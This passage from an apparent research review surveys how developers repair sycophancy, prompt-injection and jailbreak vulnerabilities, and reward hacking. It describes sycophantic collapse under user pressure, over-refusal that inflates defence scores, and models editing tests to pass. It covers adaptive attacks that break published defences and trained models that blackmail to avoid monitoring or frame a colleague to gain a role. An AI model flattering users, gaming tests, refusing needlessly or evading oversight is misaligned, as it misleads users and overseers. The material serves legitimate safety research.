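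The restored version probably still had a good deal of sycophancy. OpenAI said only that it gave more balanced responses, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. GPT-4o was among the most socially sycophantic of the eight models in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison, though they may not have tested the version that OpenAI restored. In later measurements for GPT-5, OpenAI also found sycophancy in the most recent GPT-4o of that summer.

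OpenAI also promised to change its release process by adding sycophancy tests to its deployment reviews and treating behaviour issues, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B test results look good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which some users would try a model before release and give feedback directly.

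These measures make the company more likely to notice the next failure before users do, though they don't make any model less sycophantic. They have the broadest reach in that they could catch sycophancy produced by any combination of changes, including one unlike April's. But a test can catch only the forms of sycophancy it is designed to detect. A test of whether the model gives way to users on facts, for example, could pass a model that encourages a user to resign on impulse.

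As another kind of remedy, the first account proposed letting users choose among several default personalities. This reduces the need for one personality to please everyone, but each personality needs its own training and can develop its own faults. One such personality, "Nerdy", later filled ChatGPT's answers with mentions of goblins.

### Training against sycophancy in GPT-5

OpenAI also changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored model responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. In the candle example, this signal would reward the frank answer, offsetting the signals that reward flattery. The change therefore addresses the balance of reward signals, which the company had blamed for the April failure.

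OpenAI then compared the new models with the most recent version of GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 (64% lower) and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040 (72% lower). OpenAI also examined a random sample of answers from an early trial on real traffic. With the fast model, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

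This is the clearest evidence that a later repair reduced sycophancy in a deployed model, but OpenAI gives only one overall score. It doesn't separate flattery from false agreement or the endorsement of bad plans, so one form could have fallen a lot while another hardly changed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the test used the same scoring method as the training reward. If it did, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that method detects. The trial on real traffic makes it less likely that the improvement is confined to a few prepared conversations, but the scoring could still have missed some sycophancy.

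The company said in the same document that emotional dependency and other forms of distress were especially hard to measure, and that it was still working on them. Two months later, on October 3, 2025, it released a separate update that improved how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its standards fell by 65–80%. Reinforcing negative emotions had been one of the failures in April, so a reduction this large suggests that the training against sycophancy had left a substantial part of that problem in place. We would need results from the same distress tests on GPT-4o and the first GPT-5 to know whether the earlier training had reduced it at all.

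### Developers' reports in 2026

Developers' later reports make the trend harder to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September, covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and misaligned behaviour in simulated coding tasks, among other topics, but contains no sycophancy score to compare with those for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include tests of failures related to sycophancy. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. Emotional reliance is relevant because a chatbot that always takes someone's side may be easy to depend on. However, a model can discourage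 dependence and still agree with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, so a better score on emotional reliance doesn't show that the model is less sycophantic.

Anthropic does report on sycophancy directly. Its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also mentions "wet blanket" responses, apparently meaning needlessly discouraging ones. Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked Llama-4-Scout for direct criticism and it condemned blameless people more often.

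### Independent tests

Researchers outside the companies have compared models over longer periods and have not found a steady decline in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the two models in their experiment. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. An AI judge then counted the considerations in each reply for and against that leaning. These counts measure a subtle form of sycophancy, in which every statement may be true but the selection favours the user's leaning.

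All 54 models offered more support than opposition on average. The researchers found no significant trend among models released since 2024, and the small change was towards more sycophancy. In about a quarter of the cases, the judge found no considerations on either side. The researchers counted those cases as evenly balanced, which could hide some differences between models. Even so, if companies had generally achieved a reduction as large as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and it extended to this form of sycophancy, it should be visible in the results.

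The slant may do less harm than expected. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet people who talked to it ended up less committed to that leaning than people who decided alone. They seem to have learned from the opposing arguments it did raise. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit. Counting slanted answers therefore measures only the behaviour, and a developer who cares about harm has to measure the effect on users separately.

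*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy across generations of Google's Gemini models, with tests in seven categories. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 2.0 score. The rise was modest on average but concentrated in particular categories and variants, so a developer watching only the average could have underestimated it. Whatever improved generation 3.0 seems to have only reversed the earlier rise, much as the rollback of GPT-4o did.

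The *Science* study measured, at one point in time, how often models endorse what a user has done. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that when Reddit readers had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases. They also endorsed descriptions of harmful conduct, such as forging signatures, 47% of the time. These averages combine GPT-4o and GPT-5 with nine other models, so they can't show whether GPT-5's training affected this form of sycophancy.

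For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist ran five small, informal tests on ChatGPT. The chatbot partly disagreed with a claim that social media makes people happier, then said "Broadly, yes" to the opposite claim. One person's few conversations are weak evidence, but they show a form of sycophancy that is easy to miss when a tester tries only one side of a question.

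### Sycophancy under sustained pressure

A model can also do well on a single answer and give way later in the conversation. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested this with a simulated user who is confident and wrong. The simulated user replies to what the model has just said and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations the mistaken belief is a false fact, and in another 100 it is a stereotype. The researchers count a collapse only when the model asserts the false belief as its own, without conditions. The percentages below are the share of conversations in which each model had collapsed:

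| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In 2 to 8 of each model's false-fact collapses, the model didn't give the right answer even at the start, which is ignorance rather than sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its own results may be biased. A person checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 88.

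GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed no stereotypes in the first five turns, but by turn 25 it had done so in one conversation in five, so a five-turn test would have missed the problem. Tang and colleagues also found that a user who adapts to the model's answers causes substantially more collapses than a script written in advance. OpenAI's offline test for GPT-5 used fixed messages, so a model could get a low score on it and still give in under longer pressure. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 still gave up the correct fact in most of these conversations. The researchers didn't test Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet 5 may have improved here too.

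So sycophancy has not visibly declined across the industry, though some forms of it may have declined in particular models. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measure, and Sonnet 5 less than Sonnet 4.6 by Anthropic's. To find out whether fixing one form also reduces the others, researchers would have to run the same tests on successive versions of one model and report separate results for false agreement, flattery, one-sided advice and endorsement of bad plans. The test conversations would also have to be long enough for the model to give in to the user.

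To find the cause of the collapses, Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Where this reasoning was readable, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal and maintained this until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. Its reasoning for that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer left the correction out. Teaching the model more about traffic lights would not repair this failure, because it already had the correct answer. Training would have to change whether it keeps giving that answer when a user insists on a wrong one.

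## Training a model against known attacks

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on examples of pressure so that it will keep giving the right answer under that pressure. Most of the evidence about this method comes from jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attackers in these cases look for whatever the training missed, so the cases are a demanding test of whether a fix works beyond the examples used to train it.

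### How adversarial training works

To fix the email assistant that forwarded private correspondence after following instructions in a message, its developer first collects that message and similar attacks that work. For each one, the developer writes the response the assistant should have given, which here is an ordinary summary with nothing forwarded. The developer also includes normal emails with normal summaries, so that the assistant doesn't learn to treat all its mail as suspicious. Training then adjusts the weights to make the wanted responses more likely, and the developer attacks the new model to see whether it resists.

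With a fixed collection of $n$ attacks, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta;\, a_i(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an ordinary input, $a_i(x_i)$ is the same input after an attacker has tampered with it, and $y_i$ is the desired response. The loss $L$ gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to give that response. Every term in the sum uses an attack that is already known. Once the model handles all of these attacks, the loss is close to zero and training has little left to correct, even if a reworded email would still fool the model.

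Robust optimization replaces the fixed list with a search:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A} L\big(\theta;\, a(x),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here, $A$ is the set of attacks that the search may use, and $\max$ picks the one that gives the current model its highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over pairs of inputs and wanted responses drawn from $D$, the range of tasks the model should handle. The outer $\min$ is the search for weights that keep this average low. In practice, the developer finds a strong attack on the current model, trains on it briefly, then searches again. Once the original email stops working, the search should find the reworded one, provided that $A$ contains it and the search is good enough.

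Researchers first learned how much these conditions matter from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that training on a fixed set of altered images failed quickly against adaptive attacks, while robust optimization gave meaningful protection, but only within the space of attacks it searched. Researchers also found that training against one kind of distortion often protected classifiers poorly against kinds left out of training.

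Both conditions are harder to meet for language models. An attacker can write any text, so $A$ has no natural boundary. Small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, which makes automatic search slow and unreliable.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested them against static attacks, or against generic automated attacks that used little computing power.

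The new attacks were adaptive. Each repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the defended system's responses, and used the most promising attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways. A gradient-based attack used the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. A reinforcement-learning attack trained a second model to write attacks. A search-based attack had a language model rewrite earlier attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed to write attacks in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

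The researchers didn't run all four against every defence, but chose those they expected to work best. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences:

| Kind of defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
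| A separate filter | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A check that relies on information hidden from the attacker | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. MELON's figure is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. The rate was 76% for an attacker without that knowledge. Data Sentinel's figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

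The underlying model also mattered. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who added a defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack would get a perfect score whether or not the defence did anything.

### The three defences trained on attacks

MetaSecAlign allows the clearest before-and-after comparison, because its developers made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.3 70B and Nasr and colleagues attacked both models:

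| | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the adaptive search | 100% | 96% |
| Median attempts before the first success | 14 | 37 |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of static attacks succeeded, slightly below the 5% in this test. Either figure makes the repair look very good against static attacks. Against the adaptive search, it blocked only 4% of attacks, and the rest needed about two and a half times as many attempts to succeed.

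The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on a standard set of harmful requests. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, where success meant making the model produce a set phrase instead of doing the user's task.

The attacks that got past these models were mostly new versions of familiar ones, the kind of neighbouring failure that adversarial training is supposed to cover. When Nasr and colleagues reviewed the search attack's successes, they noticed only strategies already described in the research literature or online.

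The attacking model sometimes learned a form of reward hacking, raising its score in ways that revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What an unrestricted attacker can and cannot tell us

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. This assumption is standard in computer security, where a defence that relies on attackers lacking knowledge or computing power can fail as soon as one attacker has both. They would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could beat it in a day.

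The 96% figure doesn't measure the share of real attacks that would get past MetaSecAlign, because most people who try to misuse an assistant won't build an automated search. The researchers accept that defenses such as filters can usefully block unsophisticated attackers. Extra attempts also take time and give the developer more chances to notice the attack.

How much this is worth depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

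$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, a single attempt will probably fail, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 attempts will succeed. Similarly, in the contest's challenges that used Spotlighting, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, yet contestants beat every challenge in the competition. In the 29 scenarios where contestants and the automated search could be compared, the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%.

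A developer can limit attempts from one account, but an attacker may be able to practise on a private copy of the same product and use only the attack that works. One success may be all the attacker needs if the assistant can read private email. A defence that stops casual attempts may be enough for a chatbot whose worst likely output is a rude poem.

### Missing strategies in the training data

If familiar attacks still work after training, the training examples may have covered too few of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about prompt injection, noting that defences such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign take their adversarial examples from a handful of hand-written templates. It argues that the number of strategies matters, rather than the number of examples. A strategy is a way of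 making the attacker's instruction look like something the agent should act on, so a thousand rewordings of one template add only one strategy.

One remedy is to let an adaptive attacker write the training examples. He and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, using an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker was rewarded only for success, so once it found an attack that worked, it kept producing variations, and its examples clustered around two templates.

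Across five families of attack left out of training, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so training also helped against some related attacks. But for one of those families, the rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5% before training. When not under attack, the agent completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%.

He and colleagues' own defence, RETA, also rewards the attacker for variety. A judge model gives each new attack a score $s$ from 1 to 5 for how well the strategies already collected explain it, and the attacker receives

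$$r_{\text{div}} = 1-\frac{s-1}{4}.$$

An attack gets a reward of 0 if the known strategies explain it completely and 1 if they barely explain it. The researchers then train the agent on the successful attacks, rewarding it for ignoring the injected task, finishing the user's task, and reasoning in writing about whether its next action follows from what the user asked.

They tested RETA with six kinds of adaptive attack on 40 cases for each of two models:

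| Model | No defence | MetaSecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.00% | 3.75% |

The table gives average attack success rates, and no single kind of attack succeeded more than 10% of the time against RETA. Each average covers 240 attempts, so on Qwen3-4B RETA let through 7 attacks and MetaSecAlign 30. On Llama-3.1-8B the counts were 9 and 12, a difference too small to show much.

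The evidence that variety is responsible is reasonably good but imperfect. When Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning on static attacks alone, an adaptive search succeeded in 50% of cases. This fell to 17.5% with the more varied attacks, and to 7.5% with the written reasoning and the full set of rewards added. A more direct test compared attackers with and without the reward for variety over five phases of training. Success on a family of attacks left out of training fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. However, the two runs started at very different rates and ended only five percentage points apart.

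RETA's 2.92% can't be compared with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for MetaSecAlign, because the RETA experiments used much smaller models and generally less effective attacks. In these experiments, MetaSecAlign let through only 12.5% of attacks on Qwen3-4B, and most attacks failed even with no defence. He and colleagues included a search attack with Nasr and colleagues' default settings, and it was the most successful attack against RETA. But it succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B in only 57.5% of cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search always succeeded against the undefended Llama-3.3 70B.

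### Training on plain requests

A different result suggests a repair may not need varied attacks at all. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) defended five models against jailbreaks with training data that, in one version of the experiment, contained no jailbreaks.

Without changing the model's weights, their method selects a fifth of the attention heads and scales each one's output up or down by a factor of at most five, depending on the input. It learns which heads to adjust and by how much from just 30 prompts, of which 15 are harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 are harmless requests paired with the answers the model would normally give. Obidov and colleagues then tested each model on 2,115 new harmful prompts, split equally among nine families. One family consists of plain harmful requests, and the others disguise the request or add text meant to get it past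 the model.

The undefended models rejected about 71% of the test prompts on average. When all fifteen harmful training prompts were plain requests, the models rejected 96.44%, so the attacks' success rate fell from roughly 29% to under 4%. Adding more kinds of attack made almost no difference, with models rejecting 96.58% when the fifteen prompts came from three families, including two kinds of jailbreak. Models trained only on jailbreaks written by people rejected 98.32%.

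One likely reason is that the models could already refuse these requests when someone asked plainly. Obidov and colleagues took their training refusals from the undefended models' own behaviour. A jailbreak changes how the harmful request is presented, but still contains it. If training strengthens the model's response to the request itself, the effect should carry over to many kinds of disguise, which would be an example of correlated coverage.

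Prompt injection is harder in this respect, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Forwarding an email, for example, is fine if the user wants it forwarded. The agent has to compare the instruction with the user's task, which is what RETA trains it to do. Both methods direct the model towards something the attacker can't easily change, which may explain why they address more related failures than training on the wording of attacks does.

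However, the attackers in AttentionSwitch's main test don't seem to have adapted to the defense. For two of the attack methods, the undefended models have identical scores in that test and in a separate adaptive test. The researchers apparently prepared the main test's attacks against the undefended models and then reused them on the defended ones.

In the adaptive test, both methods revised their attacks against the defended model. Models trained on plain requests rejected 85.23% of these attacks on average, so about 15% succeeded, up from about 5% for the same two methods in the main test. That is still much lower than the 41% for undefended models, but both methods are general-purpose and neither was designed to defeat AttentionSwitch. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of evaluation as too weak, and their results suggest that a more determined attacker would do better.

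### Over-refusal as a false sign of success

A model that refuses nearly everything will do very well on a test of jailbreaks it wasn't trained on. Its developer may then conclude that the repair generalised, even though the model hasn't become any better at telling an attack from an ordinary request.

Obidov and colleagues' comparisons show how misleading the attack results can be. They trained the same models with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and with a lighter form that trains small additions to the model. They also measured how often each version answered ordinary requests, and how often it refused harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football. These are averages over the five models, each trained on 30 examples:

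| Repair | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% |
| Lighter fine-tuning | 95.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% |

The three repairs look almost the same in the first column of results, but the other columns show that ordinary fine-tuning made most of the models useless. Four of the five also dropped to about the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so they had become less capable as well as less willing to help. In the most extreme case, the lighter fine-tuning made one model reject 99.95% of attacks but answer only 1.2% of ordinary requests.

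Over-refusal can also increase gradually. When Obidov and colleagues gave AttentionSwitch 120 training examples instead of 30, it rejected 99.05% of attacks, up from 96.58%, but it also refused 13.04% of the harmless but alarming requests, up from 10.08%. Some of the added protection may therefore come from greater caution in general. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but it cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

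When a defense makes jailbreaks succeed less often, the model may be recognizing attacks better or just refusing more requests of every kind, and only a test on harmless requests can distinguish the two. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that a reminder in the system prompt cut the success rate of 20 jailbreaks from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another. They didn't measure how many harmless requests the reminder caused the models to refuse, so either explanation could account for the drop.

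With prompt injection, refusing is often itself a failure, because the user has asked for something legitimate. Suppose the email assistant has learned to distrust its mail. When the user asks it to add the meeting in this morning's message to the calendar, it won't use the date in the message. He et al. found similar cases in RETA, where the agent blocked the injected task but also abandoned the user's, because it treated necessary information as unsafe. On Qwen3-4B, RETA let through fewer adaptive attacks than MetaSecAlign, but it also completed fewer of the users' tasks during those attacks (55.8% compared with 69.2%).

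## Repairing reward hacks

A reward hack needs only a flaw in the score, whereas a jailbreak involves an attacker who can keep finding new ways to disguise a request. Developers have more places to intervene against a reward hack because they control the score, the training tasks and the examples the model learns from, but each repair requires different knowledge about the hack.

Suppose the supplier of the postage agent finds out where the test editing came from. During reinforcement learning the agent could write to the test file, and it received a reward of 1 whenever the tests passed. The supplier has five ways to repair this:

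| Repair | What the supplier does | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Close the loophole | Makes the test file read-only during training | Knowledge that the loophole exists |
| Penalise detected hacks | Lowers the reward when the agent has changed the test file | A detector that works on every attempt |
| Filter earlier training data | Removes examples of test editing before reinforcement learning starts | A reliable check of each example, made once |
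| Inoculation prompting | Tells the agent during training that editing the tests is allowed | A description of the hack the agent may learn |
| Alter internal representations | Suppresses the internal activity that accompanies hacking | Contrasting examples and access to the model's activations |

Unlike the other methods, inoculation prompting lets the agent hack during training and tries to stop the hacking from making the agent worse in other ways.

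### Closing the loophole

Making the test file read-only is usually the simplest repair, and it can keep a model from learning to cheat. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. In one version of the training, the models could rewrite the code that ran the tests, though nobody suggested it. In the other, they couldn't. They then gave every trained model that access and measured how often it cheated. Models trained with access had hack rates of 99.9% and 78.9%, compared with 2.5% and 1.9% for models trained without it. The models trained without access also solved more problems honestly, 15.2% compared with 1.2% for Phi-4-mini.

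These models had never learned to hack, so the result is weaker evidence about an agent that already does. Closing one loophole also leaves open any that the supplier has missed. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that a read-only test file still allows hard-coding.

Reward hacking can seem to stop on its own, so a check at the wrong time can miss the loophole. For about the first ten training steps, Wu and Tang's models often rewrote the tests, but most attempts failed because the models' own code couldn't pass the rewritten tests either. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems, but mostly failed at that too. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any code would pass.

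Hacking returned because honest solutions earned so little reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, though Llama-3.2-3B still went back to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards training, hacking returned sooner under tighter limits. A supplier who can't find every loophole can therefore lower the risk somewhat by training the agent on tasks it can do.

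### Penalising detected hacks

If the supplier has to leave the test file writable, it can compare the file before and after each attempt and reduce the reward when the file has changed. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this repair in a setting where a program can identify every hack.

They based their task on the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 35 from 3, 5 and 20, for example, one can write 20 + 3 × 5. The model receives one file containing the puzzle and another containing a test of the answer, and it returns both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the puzzle or the test. The proxy reward $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward $R_{\text{true}}$, which the model never sees, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward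 of 1 and a true reward of 0. The researchers subtracted a penalty $p$ from its reward:

$$R = R_{\text{proxy}}\,\big(1-p\,(1-R_{\text{true}})\big).$$

A correct solution therefore earns 1, a hack earns $1-p$, and an attempt that fails the test earns 0.

The penalties tested were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Even with the largest, a hack earns a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earns nothing. The model therefore does better by solving a puzzle than by hacking it, but hacking is still its best option when it can't solve the puzzle. Likewise, if the postage agent couldn't find a function that passed the fifth test, it would earn more reward by editing the test than by reporting the problem, unless the supplier raised the penalty to 1 or rewarded the report.

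Khalifa and colleagues tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model in their study. All three held the hacking rate below 20% during training, and the larger ones worked better. The model also kept improving at the puzzles. Instructions not to tamper with the tests suppressed hacking faster but damaged honest performance. The stricter wording drove the true reward to zero, and the milder wording left it at about 40%.

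The penalties also reduced hacking on tasks that weren't part of the training. The researchers gave the model ordinary programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset, and showed it only some of the tests. An AI judge then looked for hacks among the solutions that passed the visible tests. Without a penalty, the rate of hacking was 0.38 on HumanEval and 0.14 on the LeetCode problems. It fell steadily as the penalty increased, to 0.15 and 0.03 at the largest penalty.

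This model also hacked the HumanEval problems differently, hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, whereas in the Countdown task it had learned to override the test. A penalty triggered by changes to files thus reduced a kind of hacking that no comparison of files would detect. Penalising the postage agent's test edits could therefore make hard-coding rarer too. The effect may not extend beyond coding, and the Auditors that Beigi and colleagues trained on sycophancy were much less effective against code gaming.

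This is some of the best evidence that repairing one reward hack affects its neighbours, but the repair was incomplete. Before this training, the model's hacking rate on HumanEval was only 0.03, so 0.15 is still five times the original rate. The penalty also acted while reinforcement learning was building up the habit. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can limit how far hacking spreads during training, but it did not test how well a penalty would remove a habit that had already spread. Only one model received the penalties, and the judge's agreement with human reviewers, corrected for chance, was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

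In most real tasks, detecting hacks is the harder problem. Comparing files will reveal an edited postage test but not a function with five prices written into it. A supplier could use another AI model to judge each attempt, but the judge will make mistakes. Wu and Tang tried this with Claude 4.5 Haiku as the judge, and their two models still had hack rates of 31.6% and 23.6% after training. Each hack that the judge misses earns the full reward, so penalising the hacks it detects can teach a model to hide its hacks rather than stop hacking.

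### Filtering earlier training data

The model in the penalty experiments had become prone to hacking before reinforcement learning began. Developers often prepare a small model by fine-tuning it on solutions written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common, kept only those that passed the test. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and this filter didn't remove successful hacks, because they also passed the test. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining examples, about 1.2%, were hacks.

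Those few examples had a large effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, and Qwen was not one of them. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions and the same reinforcement learning, it hacked more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same examples and still didn't learn to hack.

When the researchers removed all the hacks from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open and using it carried no penalty. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any repair they tried. They recommend filtering wherever a developer can verify the examples, and penalties elsewhere, because filtering checks each example only once, while a penalty requires a working detector throughout training.

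For the postage agent, the supplier would have to run each example function on parcels that aren't in the tests and discard the functions that return wrong prices. If the supplier checked only whether each function passes its tests, it would keep the hacks.

An incomplete filter may only delay the problem. In another experiment, the researchers built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B learned to hack more slowly from the 5% set, but its hacking rate eventually reached about 0.8 with all three. Filtering also doesn't help when a model discovers a hack itself, as two of the eight did. The researchers measured spread to other coding tasks for the penalties but not for filtering, so it is unclear whether filtering protects those tasks too.

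### Inoculation prompting

Reward hacking can do damage outside the task where a model learned it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and try to undermine oversight, an example of emergent misalignment. A likely explanation is that pretraining links cheating on tests with bad conduct in general, so learning to cheat makes other bad conduct more likely.

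Inoculation prompting is meant to weaken that link. During training, the developer uses an added message to tell the model that the hack is acceptable in this setting. The model may then learn to do something it has permission to do, rather than to break rules when doing so is rewarded.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems based on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. The prompt described the available hacks. In some runs, they also told the model that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. As a control, they trained other models on a version of the tasks with every loophole patched.

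They then tested the models in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could invent a compliance violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. An automated auditor also held long conversations with each model and scored eight kinds of misconduct. The overall score is the average of these ten measures.

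Without inoculation, models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned. With it, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack, although they still hacked the training tasks. If the supplier used inoculation on the postage agent, the agent might be no more likely to frame a colleague than one that had never learned to hack, but it could still give the firm a function that charges the wrong postage.

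Khalifa and colleagues got what looks like a better result with inoculation. Their models hacked almost 100% of the time during training, but almost never once the researchers removed the permission. Jose and Stastny report hacking during training, while the permission was still in place, so the two findings are compatible. The habit may be tied to the prompt, in which case a similar prompt could bring it back. Other misbehaviour can also remain after inoculation prompting.

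Researchers disagree somewhat about how reliable the method is. Jose and Stastny discuss a replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks.

### Teaching the same message through documents

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the prompt's message beforehand and carry it into training that didn't include the prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses, trained the model on them, and then ran the same reinforcement learning without the inoculation prompt.

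The model seemed to have accepted the message. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate, and rated its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than models without inoculation. Its four training runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without inoculation. The documents had raised misalignment on the blackmail test before any hacking began, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test.

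In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on about 19,000 documents that associated reward hacking with moral reasoning that judges actions by their consequences. Models that then learned to hack did reason more in that style. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could create a new association but not override the existing one between hacking and misconduct. This training used about 200 million tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions, so a much larger set of documents might have overridden the existing association.

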